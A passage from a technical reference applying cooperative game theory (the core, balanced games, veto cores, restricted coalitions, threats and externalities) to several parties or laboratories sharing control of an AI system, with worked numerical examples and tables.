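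The figure of ¾ depends on how much the parties like their second choices. If a second choice is worth a fraction m of a first choice, and a last choice is worth nothing, the same steps show that the game is balanced exactly when

$$s\le\frac{(1+m)(2-m)}{3}.$$

This limit is ⅔ when m is 0 or 1 and is highest, at ¾, when m = ½, as in the illustration. So proportional control always satisfies Scarf's condition, and anything above ¾ always violates it. The core can be nonempty even when the game is not balanced. If m = 0.9, the game is balanced only up to about s = 0.70, but each of the three objectives is in the core up to s = 0.9. Under b, for instance, party 1 gets 90% of its best payoff and party 2 gets its best payoff, so no pair can offer either of them more.

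### A single fixed objective

Suppose the parties must choose one objective and keep it, and that a breakaway pair must do the same. Under a, party 1 has its first choice, so only parties 2 and 3 could block. They would switch to c, which would change party 2's payoff from 0 to s and party 3's from 1 to 2s. Party 3 gains only if s > ½, so a is in the core when s ≤ ½, and by symmetry so are b and c. When s > ½, the core is empty.

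Scarf's condition, that the game be balanced, fails here for every positive s. Each pair has an objective that gives both its members at least s, so (s, s, s) is feasible for all three pairs. It is not feasible for the three parties together, because every fixed objective gives somebody 0. The game therefore has a nonempty core without being balanced when s is positive and at most ½.

Billera's unequal weights do show that this core is nonempty. If party 3 gets no weight in either of its pairs, it can use up its time only alone or in the grand coalition. Any payoff vector feasible for a π-balanced collection without N therefore gives party 3 at most 0 and the others at most 2s each. When s ≤ ½, these amounts are no more than b's payoffs of 1, 2 and 0.

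| s | Most a pair can give both members equally, with lotteries | Core with lotteries | Core with one fixed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | ⅔ | Nonempty | a, b and c, and some lower payoffs |
| ⅔ | 8/9 | Nonempty | Empty |
| ¾ | 1 | Only the equal lottery | Empty |
| 1 | 4/3 | Empty | Empty |

In this illustration, forbidding lotteries makes even proportional control unstable. But lotteries can also make a stable choice unstable. Under majority control without lotteries, a fourth objective worth 1 to everybody would be in the core, because no other objective gives two parties more than 1. With lotteries, two parties can get 4/3 each by mixing objectives, so the fourth objective is no longer in the core. To stay there, it would have to be worth at least 4/3 to everyone.

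Zeckhauser's 101 Club has the same problem. Fifty members love football, fifty love ballet and one loves musical comedy. The football and ballet fans like a musical only slightly more than each other's favourite. In votes between two certain options the musical wins, but a coin toss between football and ballet beats it by 100 votes to 1. The coin toss can itself lose to something else. If the football and ballet fans disliked each other's favourite more strongly, they would prefer the musical to the coin toss, and nothing would beat it.

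### What determines s

The voting rule is the most direct way to set s. If any two parties can give the AI any objective, s is 1. If the AI does nothing useful without unanimous agreement, s is 0. A charter could also fix a value in between, for example by letting any two parties direct 70% of the AI's working time and leaving the rest idle unless all three agree.

A low s has drawbacks. *Lit review of some international organisations* associates unanimity with slow decisions but a low risk of exploitation, which makes it easier to persuade states to join. It associates majority voting with quick decisions and a higher risk of exploitation. In the illustration, unanimity (s = 0) also leaves objective a in the core, even though a gives party 2 nothing.

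A voting rule has little force if two parties can copy the AI and run it themselves, so s also depends on who has its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. One suggestion, from a discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, is to give each party an encrypted piece of the weights instead of a full copy. The proposal is based on the organisation through which countries shared communications satellites. If any two parties can reconstruct the model from their pieces, s can be close to 1, but if all three pieces are necessary, a pair that leaves has to build a new system.

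Dividing the computing power works too, but s measures the value a pair gets, which need not be proportional to its computing power. Suppose the value of an AI grows with the square root of the computing power that runs it. A pair with two thirds of the computing power then gets about 82% of the value, which is above the threshold of ¾. To keep s at or below ¾, the pair must have no more than 9/16 of the computing power, or about 56%.

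If a pair can build a rival system, s is the rival's value to the pair relative to the shared system's. An agreement that is stable when the rival would be half as good can fail as the rival improves. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends that such a project have at least a short-term monopoly on artificial general intelligence, partly to allow time to slow development. In the illustration, a monopoly that also bound the project's own members would lower s. The Intelsat discussion proposes limited membership and strict information security for contractors, which would make it harder for members to build a rival with what they learn in the project.

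### How often preferences form cycles

A cycle is unlikely when there are few parties and few objectives. If each of three parties is equally likely to have any of the six rankings of three objectives, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a majority cycle, or one in 18. Cycles become common with more options. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study people who rank possible responses from a language model, with each person's ranking drawn at random from a distribution that may favour some rankings over others. With three or more people, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, and the probability that some response beats all the others falls to 0. Real opinions have more structure than random rankings, so we cannot infer from these results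 how often a particular group's rankings will form a cycle.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train language models on people's preferences, handles a cycle badly. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and the language model learns to produce responses with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under ideal conditions the reward model ranks responses as a Borda count would, by how often people prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative. If the developers first keep only the majority's choice for each pair, the ranking depends on how many majority contests each response wins.

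Both methods give a three-way tie in the illustration. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) discuss the same cycle in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, with three people ranking colours. They expect the randomness of training to give one option a slightly higher reward, and the model to lean towards that option. If the three parties' AI settled on one objective in this way, the result would be in the core only when s ≤ ½.

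Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend a maximal lottery instead. If we draw one outcome from this lottery and another from any competing lottery, on average at least as many people prefer the first outcome as prefer the second. Such a lottery always exists, and for the cycle it is the equal lottery. This is consistent with the empty core under majority control. When parties 1 and 2 move c's probability to b, each one's expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the average vote between draws from the old and new lotteries is still a tie. A maximal lottery therefore need not satisfy parties who compare expected payoffs and have the power to change the lottery.

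### Limiting coalitions by veto power

In 1981, Hervé Moulin proposed another kind of stability, the proportional veto core. It gives each coalition the power to rule out some of the alternatives, rather than measuring how much the coalition could gain by leaving. A coalition blocks an alternative if all its members prefer a large enough share of the other alternatives to it. That share must exceed one third of all the alternatives if the coalition contains two thirds of the people, and two thirds if it contains one third of them. Moulin proved that with finitely many alternatives, there is always at least one that no coalition blocks, whatever the preferences.

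*Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) uses a version of the test that all three objectives in the illustration pass. Parties 2 and 3 both prefer c to a, but to rule out a they would both have to prefer more than one third of the list to it, and c is exactly one third. So this test does not help choose among fixed objectives in a cycle, though it would rule out an objective that two parties both ranked last.

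Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, extend the idea to an AI that acts on behalf of several people with different reward functions. They represent each policy, or way of acting, by how often it leads the AI to take each action in each situation. The policies form a geometric shape, and the volume of a region measures its share of all the policies. A coalition S out of n people blocks a policy if its members all prefer a region with a share of at least

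$$1-\frac{|S|}{n}+\varepsilon,$$

where ε is a small positive margin. The resulting core is never empty. To find a policy in it, each person in turn removes roughly the worst 1/n of the original volume from what is left. Choosing the remaining policy with the largest total reward also ensures that no other policy would be better for someone without being worse for someone else. Who can veto what does not depend on the scale of anyone's rewards, so nobody can gain veto power by doubling her numbers.

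If the policies are the lotteries over a, b and c, this test gives a clearer answer than the test for fixed objectives. Party 2 can veto a by itself, because it prefers every other lottery. Likewise, party 3 can veto b and party 1 can veto c. The equal lottery survives, since each party prefers half of all lotteries to it and any two parties both prefer only one sixth of them. But being in the veto core only means that no coalition can veto the equal lottery. Two parties who can take over the AI and get 4/3 each could still do so.

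Alamdari and colleagues also prove that there is always a policy that is at least as good for every person as about 37% of all policies, measured by volume. In a simulation, five people each cared about incidents at a different warehouse, and the AI could inspect at most one warehouse at a time. Choosing the policy with the highest such percentage for every person gave a Gini index of 0.02, where 0 means that everyone does equally well. Maximising total reward gave 0.44 and almost ignored one person.

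*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses the veto core to choose a statement from the practically unlimited number that a language model could write. It measures a set of statements by the probability that the model produces one of them. Its method samples a list of statements and repeatedly asks a randomly chosen person to remove the one she likes least, until one is left. With high probability, this statement is in the veto core with margin ε. The number of samples and questions grows roughly as 1/ε², however many people there are. No method can use substantially fewer in the worst case. Without a margin, the veto core can be empty when there are infinitely many alternatives, for example if everyone prefers each statement on an endless list to the one before it.

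The distribution of statements affects how large a group must be to veto a statement. If a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time, a group of slightly more than 1% of the people can veto the insult. Chooi and colleagues therefore say that the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the people who will use it.

The experiments compared several methods of choosing a statement, using 100 simulated people and 100 statements for each topic. Each method was given only 20 of each. A statement's score was the smallest margin at which nobody could veto it, so lower scores are better. On abortion, a veto procedure averaged 0.0008. The Schulze method, a majority-based rule used in an AI mediation system called the Habermas machine, averaged 0.011. Choosing the statement with the most first places averaged 0.087, worse than the 0.061 for a random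 choice. A language model given only the topic scored 0.010 with a mixed population, but 0.28 when all the simulated people were conservatives, compared with 0.0013 for the veto procedure in that case.

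## Parties in a line or a hierarchy: limits on which coalitions can break away

Lowering s weakens all the pairs equally. Another way to get a nonempty core is to leave some pairs at full strength and forbid others. In the pairing game, each pair gives 2 to one partner and 1 to the other, and the core is empty when only one pair can form. If a rule forbids players 3 and 1 to work together, players 2 and 3 can form a pair with payoffs (0, 2, 1), and no coalition can block them, because {3,1} was the only pair that could have. Player 1 would like to work with player 2, but player 2 would drop from 2 to 1.

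The rule would work with any other payoffs. Both remaining pairs contain player 2, so neither can break away once she has the better of the partners willing to join her.

### Collections that contain a partition

To generalise this, we fix a list of permitted coalitions, which includes each player alone. A group not on the list can do only what its permitted parts can do separately. We also assume that the grand coalition can do anything that a partition of the players into permitted coalitions can do. Bludov and Musin call this assumption sometimes natural. Under these conditions, the core is nonempty, whatever the payoffs, if every balanced collection of permitted coalitions contains a partition of the players.

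The proof takes two lines. A payoff vector that is feasible for every coalition in a balanced collection is feasible for every coalition in the partition it contains, so the grand coalition can achieve it by letting those coalitions work separately. The game is therefore balanced, and Scarf's theorem gives a core outcome. (If the collection includes a group that is not on the list, we first replace it with the permitted parts that achieve the vector, each with the group's weight. Every player's weights still sum to 1.)

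The condition is also necessary for the core to be nonempty for all possible payoffs. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Nonemptiness of the Cores* (Kaneko, 1980) gave a condition of this kind for games with and without side payments, and *Cores of Partitioning Games* (Kaneko and Wooders, 1982) developed the theory. To see why the condition is necessary, take a balanced collection on n players that contains no partition. Let each coalition S in the collection have a total of |S| to divide freely, and let every other permitted coalition have 0. The weighted total is n, because each player's time adds up to 1. But any partition includes at least one coalition from outside the collection, which gets 0, so the players can get at most n − 1 in total. If the grand coalition can do no better than a partition, the core is empty by the Bondareva–Shapley theorem.

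Le Breton, Owen and Weber (1992), in *Strongly Balanced Cooperative Games*, restated the condition as a problem about colouring coalitions, which is equivalent to a timetabling problem. Suppose each coalition in some selection from the list has to meet for one hour, and coalitions that share a member can't meet in the same hour. If the busiest player has k meetings, the timetable needs at least k hours. The condition holds exactly when k hours are enough for every selection. The three pairs fail because each player has two meetings but the pairs need three hours. Boros, Gurvich and Vasin (1996), in *Stable Families of Coalitions and Normal Hypergraphs*, found that the same condition determines which lists guarantee a non-empty core in games described by the moves available to each player.

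Kaneko and Wooders thought that the condition looked extremely restrictive. They also showed that large games can do without it, at least approximately, if the players fall into a few types and the permitted coalitions are small. The pairing game suggests why. With two players of each type, six people can form one pair of each kind, and everybody gets 1 or 2. Nobody can block this, because every possible pair includes someone who would get only 1. With 101 players of each type, 100 of each can pair off like this, leaving only three people over. Because the result is for large games, it is little help to three laboratories.

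### Two-sided markets

Suppose the players are buyers and sellers, and the permitted coalitions are single players and pairs of one buyer and one seller. Le Breton and colleagues use the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, applied earlier to turn shares of houses into whole houses, to prove that every balanced collection contains a partition. They make a table with a row and a column for every player. The entry for a buyer and a seller is the weight of their pair, and the diagonal entries are the weights of the single players. Every row and column sums to 1, so by the theorem the table is an average of tables with a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere.

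Any one of these tables gives a partition if we read only the buyers' rows and the sellers' columns. The 1 in each of these rows and columns either matches a buyer to a seller or leaves a player alone. If we also read the sellers' rows, a seller could get a second partner, because the table need not be symmetric.

Demange (2024) recounts in *Stable outcomes in simple cooperative games* that David Gale and Shapley had already found stable matchings with an algorithm in 1962, and that Shapley and Martin Shubik proved that stable outcomes exist when partners can pay each other. The partition condition covers both cases and the cases between them.

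Limits on which coalitions can form no longer guarantee a core in a two-sided market when one side can take several partners. Demange (2006), in *The strategy structure of some coalition formation games*, gives an example with two firms and three workers. Any two of the coalitions {f₁, w₁, w₂}, {f₂, w₂, w₃} and {f₁, w₃, w₁} share a player, but no player belongs to all three. Together with {f₂}, and with a weight of ½ on each coalition, they form a balanced collection that contains no partition of the players. Such a job market may still have a core, but only if the firms' preferences have a suitable form.

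### Lines and hierarchies

The permitted coalitions can be large if the players have a natural order. *Strong tiebout equilibrium under restricted preferences domain* (Greenberg and Weber, 1986) introduced games in which the players stand in a line and a coalition can't skip anyone between two of its members. The games model communities that provide local public goods, but political parties might work this way too. In an example from *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (Igarashi and Elkind, 2016), a left-wing and a right-wing party cannot form a coalition without the centre party. The pairing game without {3,1} also has this form, with player 2 in the middle.

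To find a partition in a balanced collection, we start with any coalition in it that contains player 1 and call its last member player k. Player k spends some time in this coalition without player k + 1, so player k + 1 must spend some time without player k, in a coalition that begins with her. We add that coalition and repeat the step until we reach the end of the line. For example, {1}, {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4} are balanced with weights of ½. Starting with {1,2} gives the partition {1,2}, {3,4}, and starting with {1} gives {1}, {2,3}, {4}.

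The argument also works for a tree, which is a network without cycles, if the permitted coalitions are the connected groups. A hierarchy is a tree if everyone below the top has one immediate superior. We start with a coalition that contains the person at the top. Anyone just below this coalition has her immediate superior in it, so by the same comparison of time she belongs to another coalition without her superior. That coalition lies entirely below the first one, because a connected group containing her could reach the rest of the tree only through her superior.

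Gabrielle Demange also found a way to construct a core outcome directly, which Igarashi and Elkind describe. Starting at the bottom of the tree, it gives each player a guarantee level. This is the most she can get from a permitted coalition of herself and people below her, provided every other member gets at least their own guarantee level. The player at the top then forms the coalition that gives her this amount, and the highest remaining players do the same.

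In the pairing game without {3,1}, we can put player 3 at the top, player 2 below her and player 1 at the bottom. Player 1's level is 0, and player 2's is 1, which she can get by working with player 1. Player 3 can get 1 by working with player 2, who accepts because she would get 2. So {2,3} forms, and the outcome is again (0, 2, 1).

No coalition can block the result. Everyone ends up with at least their guarantee level, so a blocking coalition would have to give each of its members more than that level. The coalition would therefore have been available to its highest member when we worked out her level, and she would already be getting at least as much as it offers.

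The method has to consider every connected group. Twenty players in a line form 210 such groups, but twenty in a star, where one central player is linked to each of the others and there are no other links, form 524,307. Igarashi and Elkind prove that finding a core outcome is NP-hard in stars, even if players only regard each other as friends or enemies. If the central player likes everyone and the others refuse to join a group with an enemy, a core outcome must put her with the largest possible group of mutual friends, and finding such a group is a well-known hard problem.

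### Rings

Three players who can form any pair make a ring, and the three pairs are balanced without containing a partition. The same is true of any ring with an odd number of players who can pair only with their neighbours. Weights of ½ balance the pairs, but an odd number of people can't be divided into pairs. As in the pairing game, the core is empty if everybody prefers the neighbour on her right, because whoever is left over can attract the neighbour on her left.

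With five players, no three of the pairs all overlap one another, unlike the coalitions of firms and workers. Demange notes that a list of permitted coalitions must not contain three that overlap in this way, but that avoiding them is not enough, as the ring of five shows.

If larger connected groups can also form, rings with an even number of players also fail to guarantee a core. Four players in a ring have four connected groups of three. Weights of ⅓ balance these groups, but any two overlap, so a partition can include only one. If each group of three has 3 units to divide and every other group has nothing, the best partition gives the players 3 units in total, but they would need 4 to stop all the groups from leaving. Le Breton and colleagues use collections like this to prove that trees, or several separate trees, are the only networks that guarantee a core whatever the payoffs. Igarashi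 and Elkind state the same result for players who care only about which group they join and cannot pay one another.

### Deciding who may copy an AI

People who share control of an AI could apply these results by deciding which groups can copy or redirect it. For example, suppose the model's encrypted weights come in two pieces, both needed to run it. Parties 1 and 3 hold copies of one piece, and party 2 holds the other. Party 2 can then run the model with either party 1 or party 3, but parties 1 and 3 cannot run it together without party 2.

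In a larger project with a chain of command, a contract could let a group take a copy only if every member but one has their immediate superior in the group. These are exactly the groups that are connected in the hierarchy. *On group stability in hierarchies and networks* argues that hierarchies are common because they give autonomy and blocking power to a limited set of subgroups in this way.

The designers don't need to know anybody's preferences, whereas the limit on s in the previous illustration depended on how much the parties liked their second choices. The parties don't need lotteries either. When three parties who rank objectives in a cycle had to choose one fixed objective, the core was empty even with proportional control. But if parties 3 and 1 cannot act together, party 2's first choice is in the core however much control the other two pairs have.

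The guarantee depends on the list of permitted coalitions being accurate. If parties 3 and 1 can build a rival system, they are a permitted coalition in practice, even if their contract forbids it. The grand coalition must also be able to do whatever separate groups could. That is plausible if each group runs its own copy of the system. But if {1,2} and {3,4} may each redirect the same system, the four parties together can't give it both sets of objectives at once.

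Finally, the results assume that a group that leaves does not change what outsiders can get. Demange (2024) points out that this assumption fails for environmental agreements, for example, and there are no general results without it. *On the Stability of Hierarchies in Games with Externalities* (Currarini, 2003) extends the stability result for hierarchies to some games in which a group's payoff depends on how everyone else organises.

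### What the restriction costs

Player 1 gets 0 in the outcome (0, 2, 1). Players 1 and 3 would both gain by working together, and the outcome is stable only because the rule stops them. If partners could pay each other, players 1 and 3 would keep raising their offers to player 2 until she got the whole total of 3 that a pair earns.

The shared AI has a similar problem. Suppose any two parties could redirect it completely, except parties 3 and 1. Parties 1 and 2 would move any probability on objective c to b, which they both prefer, and parties 2 and 3 would move any probability on a to c. The only stable choice is then b, party 2's favourite, which gives parties 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 1, 2 and 0. Limiting every pair to three quarters of the AI's value led instead to the equal lottery, which gives each party 1.

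The pair that the rule forbids also determines who loses:

| Forbidden pair | Pair that forms | Payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| {3,1} | {2,3} | 0, 2, 1 |
| {1,2} | {3,1} | 1, 0, 2 |
| {2,3} | {1,2} | 2, 1, 0 |

If the players chose the rule by majority vote, they would face the original cycle again. Players 1 and 3 would rather forbid {1,2} than {3,1}, players 1 and 2 would rather forbid {2,3} than {1,2}, and players 2 and 3 would rather forbid {3,1} than {2,3}. So although the designers may not need to know the players' preferences, players who know their own have good reason to fight over the design.

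Demange (2006) observes that removing coalitions from the list means fewer groups can block and fewer can form. The first effect can occur without the second. Suppose players 3 and 1 may not leave together, but all three players can still agree to rotate through the three pairs. The equal outcome (1, 1, 1) is in the core, as it was when every pair could leave. But (0, 2, 1) is now also in the core, and player 1 has no threat that would move the group from there to the equal outcome.

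## Objectives that harm one party, and coalitions that can make threats

The core guarantee for the lottery over texts requires nonnegative utilities. Martínez Mori and Toriello give a small example of what can happen when one party dislikes an activity.

Three parties each have one unit of resources, which they can pool and spend on two activities. The table gives the value of each unit spent.

| Activity | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
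|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⅔ | ⅔ | −⅔ |
| 2 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

If the three together spend t units on activity 1 and the other 3 − t on activity 2, the payoffs are

$$u_1=u_2=1+\tfrac{t}{3},\qquad u_3=1-t.$$

Parties 1 and 2 can leave with their two units, spend both on activity 1 and get 4/3 each. To prevent this, a joint plan has to give at least one of them 4/3, which requires t to be at least 1 and leaves party 3 with at most 0. But party 3 can get 1/3 by leaving and spending its own unit on activity 2, so t can be at most 2/3. No plan meets both requirements, and leaving resources unused doesn't help, so the core is empty. Among the plans that give party 3 its 1/3, the best for parties 1 and 2 has t = 2/3 and gives them 11/9 each, which is 1/9 less than they can get by leaving.

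The game is not balanced, and the partition {1,2}, {3} shows this without any overlapping coalitions. The vector (4/3, 4/3, ⅓) is feasible for both {1,2} and {3} but not for the grand coalition. In the earlier proofs, the grand coalition could combine what the separate coalitions would have done. Here, combining them means two units of activity 1 and one of activity 2, which gives party 3 a payoff of ⅓ − 4/3 = −1.

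### How strong the objection has to be

Suppose three laboratories contribute equal amounts of computing power to a shared AI. Activity 1 is personalised political advertising, which laboratory 3 thinks is wrong, and activity 2 is medical research. Using the AI only for medical research would give each laboratory a payoff of 1, which makes the total payoff as large as possible. But laboratories 1 and 2 would then leave to work on advertising.

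If the laboratories could pay one another in the same units, laboratory 3 could give each of the others ⅓ to drop the advertising. The payoffs would be (4/3, 4/3, ⅓), and no coalition could do better. Payments would therefore make the core nonempty here, whereas they emptied it in the voting example at the start of this reference. Such payments may not be possible, though, if laboratory 3 objects to the advertising on moral grounds.

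The core would also be nonempty if party 3 objected less to activity 1. If a unit of activity 1 is worth −h to party 3 instead of −⅔, this happens exactly when h is at most ⅓. At h = ⅓, spending one unit on activity 1 gives everyone what they could get by leaving. Martínez Mori and Toriello's theorem doesn't cover any positive h, because a coalition could produce activity 1 alone, so their condition is sufficient but not necessary for a nonempty core.

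The core can be empty even when the parties agree about almost every activity. Martínez Mori and Toriello point out that we can replace activity 2 with many distinct activities, each worth ⅓ to everybody, without changing anybody's options. With 96 of them, party 3 agrees with the others about 96 of the 97 activities, but the core is still empty. The cosine similarity between party 3's list of values and theirs is then 0.92, where identical lists score 1. Someone surveying the laboratories could find near-complete agreement and miss the one activity that breaks up the project.

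### Harm that persists after a split

The example assumes that each coalition's payoffs depend only on its own resources, so party 3 escapes the harm by leaving. This is reasonable if laboratory 3 objects to taking part in the advertising, but not if the advertising is directed against laboratory 3, which would then suffer whether or not it had left.

In that case party 3 gets ⅓ from its own unit and loses 4/3 from what the others do, for a total of −1. The plan with t = 1, which gives (4/3, 4/3, 0), is now in the core. Parties 1 and 2 can't get more than 4/3 by leaving, and party 3 would drop from 0 to −1 by leaving. The joint project is stable only because party 3's alternative has become worse, since the project itself is no better than before.

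This calculation assumes that after a split, activity 1 still harms parties on the other side but activity 2 doesn't benefit them. If party 3's medical research helps everyone, parties 1 and 2 can expect 4/3 + 1/3 = 5/3 each after a split, and they will reject (4/3, 4/3, 0). Whether a plan is stable therefore depends on what a departing coalition expects the outsiders to do.

*Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) lists several standard assumptions about how outsiders respond when a coalition forms. Under the α-assumption, which corresponds to Aumann's α-effectiveness, a coalition counts only on what it gets if outsiders do their worst. Under the γ-assumption, outsiders remain separate. *The w-value* (2025) applies the γ-assumption to pollution control, with each outsider responding in its own interest.

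| Assumption about a split | Parties 1 and 2 get together | Party 3 gets alone | Stable plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effects on outsiders | 4/3 each | ⅓ | None |
| Outsiders do their worst (α) | 4/3 each | −1 | t from 1 to 2 |
| Outsiders act separately in their own interest (γ) | 5/3 each | −1 | t = 2 only |

The only stable plan under the γ-assumption gives (5/3, 5/3, −1). The parties would get the same result without any agreement, since parties 1 and 2 would each choose activity 1 and party 3 would choose activity 2. Party 1 can count on 5/3 even by itself, because party 2 will choose activity 1 anyway.

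Scarf proved in 1971 that, under the α-assumption, a general class of games has a non-empty core. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis (2025), in *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core*, explain that the theorem covers games in which players choose their own strategies and have continuous, quasi-concave utility functions, even if those utilities depend on what others do. The example with two activities meets these conditions. The theorem does not extend to the β-assumption, under which the departing coalition can wait to see how outsiders act. Scarf found that examples with an empty core are easy to construct under that assumption.

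Scarf's theorem also does not allow payments between players. Shapley and Shubik (1969), in *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities*, studied players who can dump garbage in one another's yards. Suppose three players have one bag each, and every bag in a player's yard costs her 1. Two players can put both their bags in the third player's yard and receive at most one bag in return. If they can pay each other, they can split that cost equally, so every pair would reject an outcome that costs the two of them more than 1 in total. To satisfy every pair, the three players' costs would have to add up to at most 3/2, but the three bags cost 3 in total, so the core is empty. Without payments, one bag in each yard is stable under the α-assumption, because the outsider could put her bag in the yard of either partner, who would then be no better off.

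However, the α-core may depend on threats that nobody would carry out. To hold parties 1 and 2 to 4/3 each, party 3 would have to leave its own unit idle, which would lower its payoff from −1 to −4/3. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) gives an example of a core outcome that depends on such a threat. It also defines a "strong core", in which the players left behind will punish a departing coalition only if this doesn't make them worse off than they were originally.

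Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis limit the threats differently. In their example, three people each have one unit of a good, and each person's payoff is her own consumption minus the larger of the other two people's. The allocation (0, 3/2, 3/2) gives person 1 a payoff of −3/2. If she leaves with her own unit and fears that somebody else will consume all 3 units allowed in principle, she expects 1 − 3 = −2 and stays. But she has taken one unit with her, so nobody else can consume more than 2. Her worst payoff from leaving is therefore −1, which is better than −3/2, so she should leave.

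A core outcome still exists, under general conditions, when each outsider can do only what she could achieve in some coalition. Greg Holly showed in 1994 that the core can be empty with three people if the outsiders' responses must also be feasible for all of them together.

Benefits that persist after a split can also make an agreement unstable. Suppose three laboratories get 9 in total from sharing safety research, or 3 each. If one leaves, it gets 4 if the other two keep working together and 2 if they separate. The remaining pair gets 4 in total. A laboratory that thinks the others will stay together with probability p expects 2 + 2p from leaving, so it will leave if p is above ½. If all three think so, each demands more than 3, their demands total more than 9, and the core is empty. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos prove that, in games of this kind with identical players, an equal division is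 stable if players assign low enough probabilities to large groups of outsiders staying together, and if those probabilities fall suitably as the number of players grows.

### A threat that empties the fractional core

In the cases above, outsiders affect how much a departing coalition gets. The November 2026 version of Bludov and Musin's paper also lets a coalition reject an outcome because of what it gives outsiders. In addition to its payoff set V(S), each coalition S other than N has a threat set T(S) of payoffs to outsiders. S can reject an outcome if it could give each of its members more, as before, or if the outsiders' payoffs lie strictly inside T(S).

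For example, if the other players abandon a player who can inflict a total loss of 1 on them, they can operate only if they produce at least 1. Her threat set therefore contains the outcomes in which the others get a total of 1 or less.

In their three-player example, every coalition, including the grand coalition, can produce a total of at most 0. Without threats, (0, 0, 0) is in the core. Now let player 3 reject any outcome that gives players 1 and 2 a total of less than 1. The other coalitions can threaten outsiders only when the outsiders' total is below −1.

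No player will accept less than 0, so the other coalitions' threats have no effect. To satisfy player 3, players 1 and 2 must get at least 1 in total. The grand coalition can't provide this, so the core is empty.

The fractional core is empty too, which never happens in an ordinary NTU game. In any balanced collection, players 1 and 2 must each belong to a coalition with positive weight. That coalition can't be {3}, and threats by coalitions other than {3} have no effect, so it must be able to produce its members' payoffs. But its members have a total of 0 to divide and none accepts less than 0, so each gets 0. Players 1 and 2 need a total of 1. Dividing their time differently doesn't help, because no coalition produces anything.

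Shapley's proof fails at the boundary condition, which requires {1}, {2} and {1,2} to cover side 1–2 of the triangle. In the triangle from the pairing game, the midpoint of that side has payoffs (−4.5, −4.5, 0), and we raise all three equally. Without threats, they rise to (0, 0, 4.5), where the labels are {1}, {2} and {1,2}. With the threat, they rise to (0.5, 0.5, 5), where the only label is {3}, which isn't one of the three allowed on that side. Player 3's high payoff would normally rule out every coalition containing her, but her threat set limits only the payoffs of players 1 and 2.

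Once around the triangle from corner 1, the main labels are now 1, 3, 2, 3, 1. This sequence reverses at 2 instead of completing a cycle, so the degree is 0. A balanced collection therefore need not meet inside the triangle.

### When threats are symmetric

Bludov and Musin prove that the fractional core is nonempty under two conditions. One, which they call strong dominance symmetry, applies to every division of the players into two sides. Either each side's threats cover everything the other side can produce, with some margin, or each side can produce more than enough to make the other's threats irrelevant. The example violates this condition because player 3's threat covers everything players 1 and 2 can produce, while their threat against player 3 has no effect.

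The other condition is a form of convexity. It first combines what each coalition can produce with the threats against it. Suppose that, after this step, two coalitions can both achieve the same payoff vector, neither contains the other, and together they leave somebody out. The condition then requires that either their union or their shared members can do strictly better.

Suppose we change the example so that players 1 and 2 can also reject any outcome that gives player 3 less than 1. The game still lacks the convexity property, but we can check its fractional core directly. The vector (½, ½, 1) is at the limit of both threats, and {1,2} and {3} form a balanced collection, so the vector is in the fractional core. But its payoffs sum to 2, and the players can produce a total of only 0. A point in this fractional core may therefore be one where the threats just stop working, even though no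 coalition can produce its payoffs.

As in Scarf's theorem, the step from the fractional core to the core uses balancedness. Here, balancedness also covers payoff vectors supported by threats. In the modified example, (½, ½, 1) would be in the core if the three players together could produce 2.

Symmetry isn't always necessary. Bludov and Musin also consider three players who can each threaten everything the other two can produce, while no pair can effectively threaten the third. In the earlier example, only player 3 had this advantage. If the convexity condition holds, the labels go around the triangle twice in the reverse direction, and the fractional core is nonempty.

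### Sabotage and vetoes over a shared AI

A threat set can only make the core smaller, because it adds reasons to reject outcomes and doesn't let the grand coalition achieve anything new. Sabotage that shrinks the set of payoffs others can get by leaving has the opposite effect, because some outcomes they would have blocked become stable.

With the same two activities, suppose again that party 3 escapes the harm by leaving, and that it can also spoil a fraction q of what parties 1 and 2 produce after they leave, perhaps by interfering with their copy of the AI. Parties 1 and 2 can then count on only (1 − q) × 4/3 each. If q is 1/12, they can count on 11/9 each, and the plan with payoffs (11/9, 11/9, ⅓) becomes stable. If q is ¼, they can count on only 1 each, and the three parties can agree to use the AI only for medical research.

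These agreements depend on whether parties 1 and 2 believe the threat. If party 3 escapes the harm by leaving, it gains nothing from sabotage once the others have gone. If the harm persists, party 3 would have a reason to carry out the threat, because spoiling a quarter of the others' advertising would raise its payoff from −1 to −⅔.

Platt (2009), in *Spoilers, blocking coalitions, and the core*, examines a related problem in bargaining procedures meant to lead to core outcomes. Under the definition of the core, a coalition that can block an outcome is free to leave, whatever happens to everyone else. But those left behind may have a reason to stop it. Platt concludes that a procedure leads to all the core outcomes, and only those, if it either restricts what those left behind can do or ensures that the departure doesn't harm them. For a shared AI, when the other parties leave, either party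 3 would have to lose access to their systems or the agreement would have to compensate party 3 for their departure.

A threat in Bludov and Musin's sense may not benefit the player who makes it. If the three players in their example could produce 1 together, every core outcome would give the whole amount to players 1 and 2. Player 3 can insist that the others get enough, but this gives her no claim to a share. To bargain for itself through sabotage, a party needs to weaken the others' alternatives, as party 3 does by interfering with their copy.

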